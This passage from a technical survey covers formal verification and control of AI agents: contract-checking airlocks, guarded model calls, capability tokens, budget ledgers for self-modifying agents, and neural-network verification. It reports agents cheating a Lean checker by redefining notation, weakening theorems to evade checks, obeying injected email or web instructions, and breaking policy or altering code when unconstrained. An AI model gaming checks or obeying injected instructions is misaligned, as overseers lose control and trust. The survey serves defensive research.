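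Later the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and it tries to comply. The Airlock rejects this call too, because the address is not the consulate's. This check does not depend on recognising the email as an attack or on any information about the commission.

The situation may change while the agent looks for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock runs short control steps in which it waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request therefore includes a number *n*, and the proof must show that the call will still be safe after up to *n* control steps.

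The Airlock must also leave itself enough time and money to intervene. In another of their examples, a company lets an agent run cloud jobs on a limited budget. The main clause is

bill so far + charge per minute × minutes needed to shut down ≤ budget.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 EUR, the jobs cost 20 EUR a minute, and a shutdown takes up to five minutes. The shutdown could cost 100 EUR, so the Airlock must begin it before the bill passes 900 EUR. If the Airlock checks the bill once a minute, it can wait for the next check only if the bill is at most 880 EUR. Unlike the `spend` function, the Airlock can stop a job before it overspends, as long as the charges never rise faster than 20 EUR a minute.

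### Commitment and completion

The first main theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction, as for the computing budget. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the control steps preserve them. When the Airlock accepts a call, the agent's proof shows that every state in the tool's model satisfies the clauses, and the model includes every state that can occur. The clauses must hold during a call as well as at its end, which is why the payment tool records a commitment before it contacts the provider.

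The second theorem is about completion. A contract can end in at most one of three ways:

- It is void because the conditions for starting were not met.
- It is settled, which can happen only if the goal held when settlement began.
- It is terminated, which can happen only if a control step found a reason such as an approaching deadline.

If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. However, neither theorem guarantees that the family will get its trip, because the clauses still hold when an agent cannot find any proofs and gets nothing done.

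Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean 4, with definitions and machine-checked proofs in a public repository. The results depend on assumptions that somebody has to establish separately for each real system:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The model of each tool includes every state that can arise during a call.
- The control steps start the contract safely and keep it safe between calls.
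- The Airlock runs as designed, and in particular executes exactly the call whose proof it checked.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.
- The contract's records describe the real world accurately, and its clauses are enough to protect what the parties care about.

None of these assumptions is about the agent's intentions or abilities, so the parties can replace the agent without starting again. This depends heavily on the agent's isolation. If the agent also had its own login to the family's bank account, an accurate model of any tool would have to allow for the agent overspending through the bank while the tool was running. No call would have a valid proof, so the Airlock would have to reject them all.

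Even an isolated agent might try to change the meaning of the statement it has to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that cheated a Lean submission system by redefining its notation, which can make a demanding statement mean something trivial. The Airlock can avoid this by building the statement directly in the language of Lean's kernel, where the agent's notation has no effect.

Ciliberto and colleagues describe how to evaluate the system, such as by measuring whether agents find proofs in time and still complete useful work at an acceptable cost, but they have not yet done so. Their results cover only one agent under one contract, and they leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper. An agent that builds a successor would soon go beyond these results, because the successor may be a second agent. Even a tool that just runs code the agent has written would be hard to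 include, because the tool's model would have to cover everything the code might do. The agent would therefore need to prove something about the code itself, which is Necula's original problem.

### Proving compliance without showing the data

An ordinary proof about private records may reveal those records to whoever checks it. A company's agent might need to show a supplier that a payment is within the company's limits without revealing the company's accounts. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to such an action. The recipient can then check that the action complies with an agreed policy without seeing the private data or repeating the calculation.

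The method begins by translating the policy into arithmetic, so that zero means the policy holds and any positive number means it does not:

- "*t* equals *u*" becomes (*t* − *u*)².
- "A and B" becomes the sum of their values, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "A or B" becomes the product of their values, which is zero if either is zero.
- A limit such as "*t* is at most 2,000" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it does not.

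Suppose a policy requires that three private payments *x*, *y* and *z* add up to *t*, and that *t* is at most 2,000. Its value is (*x* + *y* + *z* − *t*)², plus 1 if *t* is over 2,000. For payments of 900, 500 and 500 with *t* = 1,900, the result is 0. If the payments are 900, 700 and 500 instead, the true total of 2,100 gives 1. If the agent falsely claims 1,900, the result is 200² = 40,000, and no other choice of *t* gives 0 either.

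The agent then produces a cryptographic proof that there are private numbers for which the value is zero. In a zero-knowledge version, the proof reveals nothing else about them. Broadly, such systems turn a long calculation into a claim that two polynomials are the same, and test that claim at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is at most a million and there are 10³⁸ points to choose from, a false claim passes the test with a probability of at most 10⁻³². The guarantee is probabilistic, so it is slightly weaker than a proof in Lean, and it usually also depends on unproved cryptographic assumptions.

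Such a certificate does not by itself show that the hidden numbers are real. An agent could invent three payments of 1 EUR, which would satisfy the same policy. The public part of the certificate has to tie the hidden numbers to the real accounts, perhaps through a bank-signed cryptographic fingerprint of those accounts. Gabbay also notes that a certificate does not show that the policy was good, that the program translating it into arithmetic was free of bugs, or that the system's parameters were chosen properly.

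The agent does most of the computing. Certificates are designed to be quick to check, but existing systems of this kind generally need far more computing to prove a result than to calculate it, often thousands of times as much. Gabbay gives no figures for his own proposal and leaves measurement to future work. For now, certificates look better suited to an occasional large payment than to every step of a long job.

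Work on Cairo, a processor design for programs whose runs come with cryptographic proofs, has dealt with part of the translation problem. *Cairo Verification*, a Lean library, includes a proof that the algebraic encoding of a program's run is correct. Avigad, Goldberg and colleagues extended the compiler for a Cairo language in *A Proof-Producing Compiler for Blockchain Applications* (2025) so that users can prove in Lean that the compiled code meets a specification. They used it to verify basic operations on two elliptic curves used in digital signatures. The Lean proof covers every run of the program, and the cryptographic proof shows that one run produced the stated result. A recipient can then accept the result without trusting whoever ran the program.

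In principle, the same technique could help the seller who fears that a buyer will take the code and refuse to pay. The hidden data would be the sorting routine and its proof, and the arithmetic would describe the proof checker. Before handing over the code, the seller could then show that it has a routine that meets the buyer's specification. But expressing a proof checker as arithmetic would take much more work than expressing the sum of three payments.

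## Agents that rewrite themselves around a fixed, verified part

The Airlock's guarantees do not depend on the agent inside it, so the parties can replace that agent without new proofs. The same idea works for an agent that keeps changing itself. Its designers prevent the agent from changing one part of the system and prove that this part enforces the requirement whatever the rest does. The agent may then rewrite the rest any number of times.

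Write θ for everything the agent may change freely, such as a model's weights, and *f*_θ for the system that results. The theorem has this form:

for every θ, and for every input *x* that satisfies the precondition, the output *f*_θ(*x*) satisfies the postcondition.

The theorem holds for every θ, so no later version needs its own proof. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because no version has to trust its successor's reasoning. But the proof guarantees only what the fixed part can enforce however badly the rest of the system behaves. For example, a fixed part that blocks excessive refunds cannot make a poor model give good advice.

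### A guarded call to a model

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to agents whose programs and weights can both change. A language model called the planner writes the agent as a program in Dafny. The program may call other models only through a guard.

Each guard has a contract and a fallback, which is an ordinary program that satisfies the contract without any model. Suppose a shop's agent decides how much to refund on a purchase. The precondition is that the price paid is at least 0. The postcondition is that the refund lies between 0 and the price, and that it is 0 if more than 30 days have passed. The guarded call would look roughly like this:

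```
def guarded_refund(paid, days):
    errors = ""
    for attempt in range(5):
        r = model(prompt(paid, days, errors))
        if satisfies_contract(r, paid, days):
            return r
        errors = failed_conditions(r, paid, days)
    return 0                              # the fallback
```

A customer paid 500 EUR ten days ago, and the model proposes a refund of 800 EUR. The proposal fails the check, so the guard calls the model again with a note in the prompt that the refund exceeded the price. If the model now proposes 350 EUR, the guard returns 350 EUR. If all five proposals fail, it returns 0.

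The proof that the guard always meets its contract has two cases:

- Some proposal passes the check. The check evaluates the contract on the actual numbers, so the proposal satisfies it.
- Every proposal fails. The guard then returns 0, which lies between 0 and any price that is at least 0, and which also satisfies the 30-day rule.

Neither case depends on how the model arrived at its proposals. The theorem would still hold if developers fine-tuned the model, replaced it or randomized its weights. The guard also always finishes, because it makes at most five attempts and every reply has a length limit.

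A program must be able to compute the check, so Banerjee and colleagues forbid contracts that contain "for every" or "there exists", which might require the guard to search infinitely many cases.

### From guarded calls to a whole agent

SEVerA builds an agent in four stages:

1. **Ideation.** The planner proposes guarded calls for the task. For each one it writes the contract, the fallback and the program that composes the prompt. Dafny's verifier checks that every fallback meets its contract.
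2. **Search.** The planner writes the agent's program, using the guarded calls and ordinary library functions.
3. **Verification.** Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the user's specification, assuming nothing about a guarded call except its contract. If this fails, the planner gets the error and tries again.
4. **Learning.** Training adjusts the models' weights, both to improve the agent's results and to make more proposals pass the checks.

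SEVerA goes through up to ten rounds of this and keeps the verified agent that scores best on the training examples.

The user writes the specification for the whole agent, while the planner writes the contracts for the individual calls. A badly chosen contract cannot weaken the guarantee, because the proof in the verification stage would then fail. Suppose the shop's specification is that the refunds on a purchase never add up to more than its price. A customer reports two faults in one 500 EUR purchase, and the planner writes:

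```
first  = guarded_refund(paid, days)
second = guarded_refund(paid, days)
```

Each refund can be up to 500 EUR, so the total could reach 1,000 EUR, and Dafny rejects the program. The planner can repair it by changing the last call to `guarded_refund(paid - first, days)`. The contract guarantees that `first` is at most `paid`, so the new call's precondition holds. It also guarantees that `second` is at most `paid - first`, so the total cannot exceed the price.

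One of the tests in *SEVerA* shows how training can proceed inside such limits. The task was to recover the formula √(1.23*x*), for *x* ≥ 0, from noisy data and a specification. The specification required a value of at least *x*^0.8 when *x* is at most 1, and of at least √*x* when *x* is at least 1. The planner's first candidate, a straight line, failed verification. A later candidate was *a*·*x*^*d*, with guards that kept *a* between 1 and 1.5 and *d* between 0.5 and 0.8. Every such pair satisfies the specification, so training could adjust *a* and *d* freely within those ranges. It produced *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, very close to the correct 1.109 and 0.5.

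Only the weights can change without a new proof. If the planner later rewrites the program, a contract or a fallback, Dafny has to verify the new version. The trusted base includes Dafny's verifier, the translator that converts the verified program into Python, and the library functions. Users specify what the library functions do, and SEVerA accepts those specifications without checking them.

### Safe agents and useful agents

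Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on several benchmarks. In HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent adds annotations such as loop invariants to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct. The specification forbids any other change to the program. In GSM-Symbolic, the agent turns a school mathematics problem into a symbolic expression that must follow a formal grammar. In τ²-bench, it acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, and every tool call must comply with company policy.

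| Tasks | Best alternative | SEVerA | Final outputs from the fallback | Solved by the fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 97.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% | 89.1% | 7.9% | 29.3% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | 66.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 5.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 52.6% | 21.6% | 5.4% |

SEVerA's agents never violated a specification on the test tasks. The theorem predicts this, so the tests mainly check the trusted base. Without constraints, the same system broke airline policy in 25.5% of conversations and altered 5.1% of the HumanEvalDafny programs it was supposed to annotate.

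More surprisingly, the constraints also improved success rates. Without them, the system solved 84.8% of HumanEvalDafny with the program left intact, compared with 97.0% with them. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the planner finds better strategies once the specification rules out shortcuts. Telling the model why a proposal failed also helped. When the model had to retry without an explanation from the guard, success on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8%.

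Some of these test sets are small. The airline set has at most 40 tasks, so the 13-point lead is about five tasks. Agent-C, the hand-built alternative in the table, used the same small model as SEVerA, Qwen3-8B. With the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C scored 47.3%, still below SEVerA. There is also little experimental evidence about changing weights. SEVerA trained the weights of only one language model, the one for GSM-Symbolic, which raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%. The weights of the model used for the Dafny tasks were not accessible, and training for τ²-bench would have cost too much.

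The last column of the table shows that an agent can be safe but almost useless. An airline agent that always used its fallback would break no policy and resolve about one request in twenty. If the shop's model always proposed too much, the contract would hold every time, but every customer would get 0 EUR, including those who deserved a refund. The shop could strengthen the contract to require a full refund within 30 days. But then the contract would determine the answer, and a two-line program could replace the model. Guarded calls are most useful when the specification rules out the bad outcomes but still leaves the model a choice.

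SEVerA keeps most of its lead when tasks answered by a fallback are excluded. The lead drops from 10.1 to 8.1 points on HumanEvalDafny and from 13.2 to 9.7 points on the airline tasks. However, SEVerA's airline agent failed to resolve nearly half of the requests.

### Programs whose types list their permissions

SEVerA produces an agent for one task, while L3M, a harness from Amazon, supports agents that work for days, write their own tools and start other agents. Eisenach, George and colleagues (*L3M*, 2026) wrote the harness in Lean, so their theorems are about the code that actually runs.

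A person first writes a grant, which lists the directories, code repositories, websites and so on that an agent may use. When the agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each permission in the grant. A token is a value that records how far a permission extends, such as which websites the agent may contact, and only one module of the harness can create it. Every function that affects the outside world needs the right token as an argument. In simplified form, the function that fetches a web page has this type:

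```
fetch : NetCap → HttpRequest → HttpResponse
```

The function `fetch` takes a network token and a request, and returns a response. Code without a network token cannot call `fetch`, because Lean's type checker rejects the call before the code runs. If a malicious web page instructs the model to upload a file to some other site, the model may well try, but its token does not cover that site.

An agent can extend the harness by writing a Lean program, which becomes one of its tools the next time it starts. The program's type lists the kinds of operation it uses and serves as its request for permission. For example, a program that counts unfinished items in a directory might declare only that it reads files. If the agent adds a line that fetches a web page, the program won't type-check until the agent also declares network access. The harness then offers the program only to agents that have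 a network token. An agent can therefore gain new tools without gaining new permissions, and a person can see what a tool can access without reading its code.

Loading Lean source code can run code, so type checking alone would come too late to prevent that. The harness first checks the program's syntax and rejects anything outside a narrow form. It also rejects programs that build their own tokens or leave a proof unfinished.

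An agent may also start a child agent, which gets a grant and a budget of model calls from its parent. The harness refuses a request for more than the parent has. For example, a parent with 100 calls might lend 40 to one child and 30 to another, which leaves it with 30. It cannot then lend 35 to a third. The theorem about budgets is that, after a batch of loans,

children's limits + parent's remaining calls ≤ parent's original limit.

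Here 40 + 30 + 30 = 100.

Eisenach and colleagues are unusually clear about where each proof stops:

| Guarantee | What they prove | What they enforce or assume |
|---|---|---|
| File tools stay inside the agent's directories | The text of a path cannot lead outside them | The harness checks for links that redirect a path while the agent runs |
| An agent has only the tokens in its grant | Starting the agent creates no others | A check on every build stops code from forging tokens |
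| A child has no more authority than its parent | This holds when the parent creates the child | A person may grant more later |
| A family of agents stays within its budget | This holds for one batch of loans | Later loans and repayments still need a proof |
| Agent-written tools add no authority | Every definition the tool names directly is on an approved list | The loading process and the definitions behind those names are safe |
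| The harness can undo a file edit | Undoing it restores the old contents | The storage system, Git, returns what the harness saved |

The guarantee about authority is harder to extend from one child to a whole family tree. Eisenach and colleagues show with a counterexample in Lean that a descendant can do more than the grant at the top of the tree allows. A child can read its parent's own branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), which the parent's stored grant does not list. The researchers prove instead that no descendant can do more than the top grant allows once each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions are added to it.

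No theorem covers a whole session, and none prevents an agent from misusing the permissions it has. An agent that may read a secret key and also publish files can publish the key. An agent could also edit L3M's source code. If its change made a theorem false, the new version would not compile, but the agent could get around this by weakening the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want somebody other than the agent to control the specification.

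### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues compared L3M with Anthropic's Claude Code on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on jobs done on a computer. Both used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. Claude Code, with all its permission checks turned off, solved 59.5% of the tasks. L3M solved 41.7% when the agent had a shell, which can run almost any command, and 27.0% when the agent had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or whose reach a token limited in advance.

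They conclude that the restricted tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. Measured by successful attempts, the proportion is closer to half, with 18 for the restricted tools and 34 for the shell. Programs the agents wrote for themselves raised the success rate from 24.3% to 27.0%, a difference of one task. The experiment therefore gives very little evidence that agents benefit from extending L3M, though the instructions did not encourage them to try.

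Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to L3M's untuned prompts and tool descriptions, and L3M did use far more text per successful attempt. But Claude Code's shell also had network access, so the comparison does not isolate how much the permission system hinders L3M.

L3M can also have a second model review each shell command before it runs. If the two models still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides. Only 2.4% of reviewed commands went to a person, and the success rate hardly changed. But review added about 85% more model calls and 50% more text.

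### An agent that can change everything except the proof checker

In SEVerA and L3M, the fixed part restricts what an agent can do. A fixed part can also serve as a judge that the agent cannot influence. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proves theorems in Lean and rewrites its own prompts, tools and working methods. It can even rewrite the code that determines how it makes the next change. The agent does all this in a workspace, while a separate runtime runs Lean, keeps the scores and manages the problems.

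An agent that edits code next to its own scoring system has an obvious way to improve its score. The runtime therefore ignores any claim of success and checks the proof again:

1. It takes the original theorem statement from its own records, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.
2. It adds the agent's proof, after rejecting any proof that contains separate Lean commands or the placeholders Lean accepts for missing steps.
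3. It runs Lean on the result and counts the problem as solved only if Lean accepts the proof.

The runtime also executes the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the workspace, and it reverts or rejects changes to protected files. These are ordinary software protections, so the claim that scores are genuine depends on the runtime's code as well as on Lean's kernel. The design does not guarantee progress. A new version can be much worse than the old one, and the runtime will just record its low score.

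In this experiment the agent did improve. The first version, which made a single attempt at each proof, solved 31 of 244 test problems (12.7%). After 15 generations, the best version solved 110 (45.1%). The practice problems became harder along the way. Whenever the leading agent did well enough, the runtime retired some of the problems that every agent in that generation had solved and added new ones. In a second run with a fixed set of practice problems, the best version solved only 32.0% of the test problems.

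The comparison between the runs with changing and fixed problems is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues ran each experiment once and tested nine agents from the first run but only two from the second. Testing more agents gave the first run more chances to produce a high score. Most of the improvement came early, since a second-generation agent already solved 38.9% of the test set. For comparison, they cite Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed agent that solves 99.2% of the same test set with a different underlying model.

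The successful agents mostly learned to write a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. They also built tools to check that cited theorems existed, because the model often invented names. Some tried splitting a theorem into smaller lemmas, but this rarely helped because only finished proofs scored. The fixed part can block useful changes as well as dangerous ones. One agent built a lemma search that had to start other programs, which the runtime forbids. Its successor removed the search and solved only 13.2% of the practice problems.

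### When every copy inherits the same budget

A program can stay within its permissions in every generation and still become more dangerous if two versions run at once. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent, *g*₀, that may spend up to 100 units and run as a single copy. It writes two successors, *g*₁ and *g*₂, both harmless improvements. Under a rule applied to each successor separately, both inherit all of *g*₀'s permissions. Each approval is correct on its own, but together the successors can spend 200 units and run as two copies.

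Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that treats a budget as something successors divide instead of copy. A ledger outside the agents' control records every generation, its parent and its spending. The main invariant is

spent by all generations + left to all active generations ≤ original grant.

Suppose *g*₀ spends 30 units and then splits into *g*₁ and *g*₂. After *g*₁ has spent 10 units, its developers find a bug and go back to the code of *g*₀. The ledger might look like this:

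| Event | Spent so far | Left to active generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*₀ starts | 0 | *g*₀: 100 | 100 |
| *g*₀ spends 30 | 30 | *g*₀: 70 | 100 |
| *g*₀ splits in two | 30 | *g*₁: 40, *g*₂: 30 | 100 |
| *g*₁ spends 10 | 40 | *g*₁: 30, *g*₂: 30 | 100 |
| *g*₀'s code replaces *g*₁ | 40 | *g*₃: 30, *g*₂: 30 | 100 |

The restored program is identical to *g*₀, but the ledger records it as a new generation, *g*₃, with a budget of at most the 30 units that *g*₁ had left. If the ledger recorded it as *g*₀ again, an agent could renew its budget by rolling itself back.

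This invariant covers a whole history of splits and replacements, whereas L3M's budget theorem covers only one batch of loans. In L3M, a parent also keeps running after it lends, while here the parent stops when its successors start.

Permissions with no number attached need a different rule. In Zhu and Wang's test implementation, two active generations may not hold the same permission, so *g*₁ might pay suppliers while *g*₂ pays refunds. Successors could still combine separate permissions in unintended ways. For example, one that may read salary records and another that may send messages outside the company could together leak the salaries. The protocol therefore requires permission for a complete action, including what data it uses and where that data goes, so permission to read salaries and permission to send public reports do not together allow sending salaries.

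The switch between generations must happen in a single step. If the ledger activated *g*₁ before stopping *g*₀, a crash in between could leave both running with the full budget. The protocol makes both changes in one database transaction, so after a crash only the old or the new generation is active.

Cancelling a permission is also harder when an agent has descendants. Someone might discover that *g*₀ was compromised from the start while one of its descendants is offline with a valid-looking record. Each generation's record lists its ancestors, and the ledger keeps a permanent list of cancelled generations. The program that approves actions compares the two lists for every action, so the descendant loses its authority as soon as it tries to act. Ordinary replacement does not cancel an ancestor, so *g*₁ can carry on after *g*₀ has stopped.

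A family of agents needs a new grant from someone independent to continue after such a cancellation or to receive more than its original grant. The new grant starts a new lifetime budget, but a separate ceiling still limits how much authority the active generations have at any one time. An agent cannot approve its own successor by creating supposedly independent reviewers, because the protocol counts only reviewers that someone else controls.

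Zhu and Wang prove these properties for a mathematical model under ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every action the rules cover must pass through the program that checks it, as with the Airlock. The ledger must also keep its records through crashes and correctly identify who is making a request. Their test implementation does not use digital signatures to verify the requester's identity, so anyone who deploys the protocol would have to add them.

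Zhu and Wang tested the implementation on 32 decisions, running each with two ways of passing messages. All 64 runs gave the expected answer, allowing the action in 28 and refusing it in 36. A separate checker accepted the records of all 64 runs and rejected 28 altered records that Zhu and Wang had resealed to look intact. The protocol also passed tests with 16 simulated crashes and 32 orderings of competing requests.

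They also connected the protocol to two existing self-modifying systems. One was the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that do well on tests. The protocol handled a change that an agent had made to its own editing tool, and it refused further requests from the old version. But each system contributed only one modified agent, so nobody has yet tested the protocol on a large population over many generations.

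## Successors made of learned weights

The guarantees of SEVerA and L3M hold whatever the model's weights are, but most of what people want from a successor depends on those weights. For example, only a well-trained model will notice that a customer asking for a refund is describing a gas leak. People would therefore like to prove properties of the weights themselves.

### Finding something to prove

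The first obstacle is the specification. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. This property is easy to write as a formula because it involves only the network's inputs and outputs.

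Suppose a network has to recognise pedestrians. Nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove local robustness instead of overall correctness. They take an image that a person has labelled and prove that no tiny change to its pixels alters the network's answer. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look nearly the same. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls such statements "properties" rather than "specifications", because the field lacks a sufficiently general language for specifications.

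"Helpful" and "honest" are even harder to specify. Whether an answer is helpful depends on what the person wanted. An honest answer is roughly one that the model believes, so a specification would have to define the model's beliefs in terms of its weights and internal calculations, which nobody can do precisely. A second model could judge the answers, as one rates the hotels in the travel contract, but then the theorem would show only that the second model rates the answers as helpful or honest.

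### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = 1.5 − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − *w* · ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

The requirement is that *y* is positive for every input. Training may change the weight *w*, which starts at 0.4.

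The simplest method of proof is to work out the range of each part of the network:

1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
2. The same is true of *x*₂ − *x*₁.
3. So *y* is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.1.

These are called interval bounds, and here they prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs at once. But if training raises *w* to 0.6, the bound becomes 1.5 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the proof fails even though the requirement still holds. The calculation allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at the same time, which would require *x*₁ to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂. Interval bounds are a form of abstract interpretation, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such techniques "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", although they work well in practice.

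Considering two cases restores the proof:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second ReLU is 0, so *y* = 1.5 − (*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is at least 0.5.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first ReLU is 0, so *y* = 1.5 − 0.6(*x*₂ − *x*₁), which is at least 0.9.

If training then raises *w* to 1.6, the requirement really is false, because with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 the output is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1.

| *w* | Interval bound | True minimum of *y* | Result |
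|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Interval bounds prove it |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | True, but the proof needs two cases |
| 1.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 | False |

A negative interval bound therefore does not show whether the network is unsafe or the method is too crude. As with ordinary programs, the builder can sometimes submit an equivalent network that is easier to verify. For *w* = 0.6, one such network is

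*y* = 0.5 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.6 · ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)).

The extra ReLU doesn't change the output for inputs between 0 and 1, but it makes clear that *y* is at least 0.5. Finding such a rewrite is easy for a network with one changeable weight and much harder for one with millions.

### Why exact checking is hard

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2^*n* cases. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so each has up to about 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary, and many ReLUs never need splitting.

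However, no algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) makes every clause true. The network calculates this for each clause:

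1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C))).

The result is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for all *n* clauses. The total can reach *n* only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast algorithm for checking networks would also solve these puzzles fast. (A further part of the network forces each input to be close to 0 or 1.)

Learned weights make it harder for the builder to supply a proof of safety. If a network is unsafe, an input that breaks the requirement is a short proof of that. But if NP does not equal coNP, as most complexity theorists believe, some safe networks have no short, quickly checkable proof of safety. Ordinary programs can lack short proofs too, but an engineer usually has a reason for expecting a program to work, and the proof can follow that reason. Training produces weights without such an explanation.

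### How far the tools reach

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared tools for verifying networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182, settling 94% of the problems.

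That percentage is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because the participants vote on which problems to include. A deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, settled 46% of the problems. The networks are also small. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights each, and the image-recognition transformers have 68,000 to 76,000, because the people who proposed them used fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but some of its problems only involve changes to a single pixel. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights, and people would want to verify much more about it than local robustness.

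Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One classifier in the competition was trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It labels 57% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 35%. For a similar classifier and changes of up to 2/255, the figures are 84% and 66%. Across six such classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs reached the 1,000-second time limit.

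The tools can also be wrong. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built with Claude Code in two months, came second in the competition with no recorded errors. Another tool, Agate, gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, partly because of a late bug, and the winner gave one. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check when a tool reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof. Until then, the whole tool is part of the trusted base, which is a concern if an AI agent wrote both the tool and the network.

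A proof about a network's mathematics may also fail to hold for the software that runs it, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the results of most calculations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers therefore cannot certify that the software is free of faults. It offers 912 test problems about actual C code, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. Rounding would not matter for the small network above, whose output never falls below 0.5 when *w* is 0.6, but it could matter if the true minimum were a billionth.

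According to Daggitt (2026), writing the network in Lean and proving theorems about it alongside the harness fails in practice, because just writing the network down may crash the proof assistant. A theorem about a whole agent may therefore have to combine a Lean proof about its code with an outside tool's result about its weights.

### Verifying again after a weight update

Each change to *w* in the example required a new check, and training may change every weight thousands of times. Reusing parts of the previous proof can reduce this work. In the example, the two ReLUs can never both be positive, whatever *w* is. A tool that stored this fact when checking *w* = 0.4 could check only the two cases for *w* = 0.6.

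An update to an earlier weight can invalidate such a fact. Suppose training changes *x*₂ − *x*₁ inside the second ReLU to *x*₂ − 0.9*x*₁. With *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.95, both ReLUs now equal 0.05. The tool therefore has to check which facts still hold after the update.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses an earlier proof's division of the problem into cases and recalculates the bounds for the updated network. On average, this made verification 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores impossible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, which makes verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but only for related questions about a network whose weights stay the same. These speedups help, but they are too small to make verifying a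 large language model feasible.

The other approach is to verify a whole region of weights in advance. In the example, the minimum of *y* is the smaller of 0.5 and 1.5 − *w*, so *y* is at least 0.1 whenever *w* lies between 0 and 1.4. Training can then set *w* to any value in that range without a new proof. If training produces 1.6, the system uses 1.4 instead. Interval bounds alone would certify only the range from 0 to 0.4, so a better proof method allows a wider range of weights.

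Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, develop this idea for real networks. They look for the largest connected region *T* of weights around the current ones such that

for every θ in *T*, the average of φ over the task's data is at most δ.

Here φ measures how badly the network does, such as its error rate on an earlier task, and δ is the limit on φ. After each update, the system moves any weights that have left *T* back into it. The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new training data, even data chosen by an attacker. To keep the guarantee for several earlier tasks, the system must keep the weights in the overlap of all the tasks' regions.

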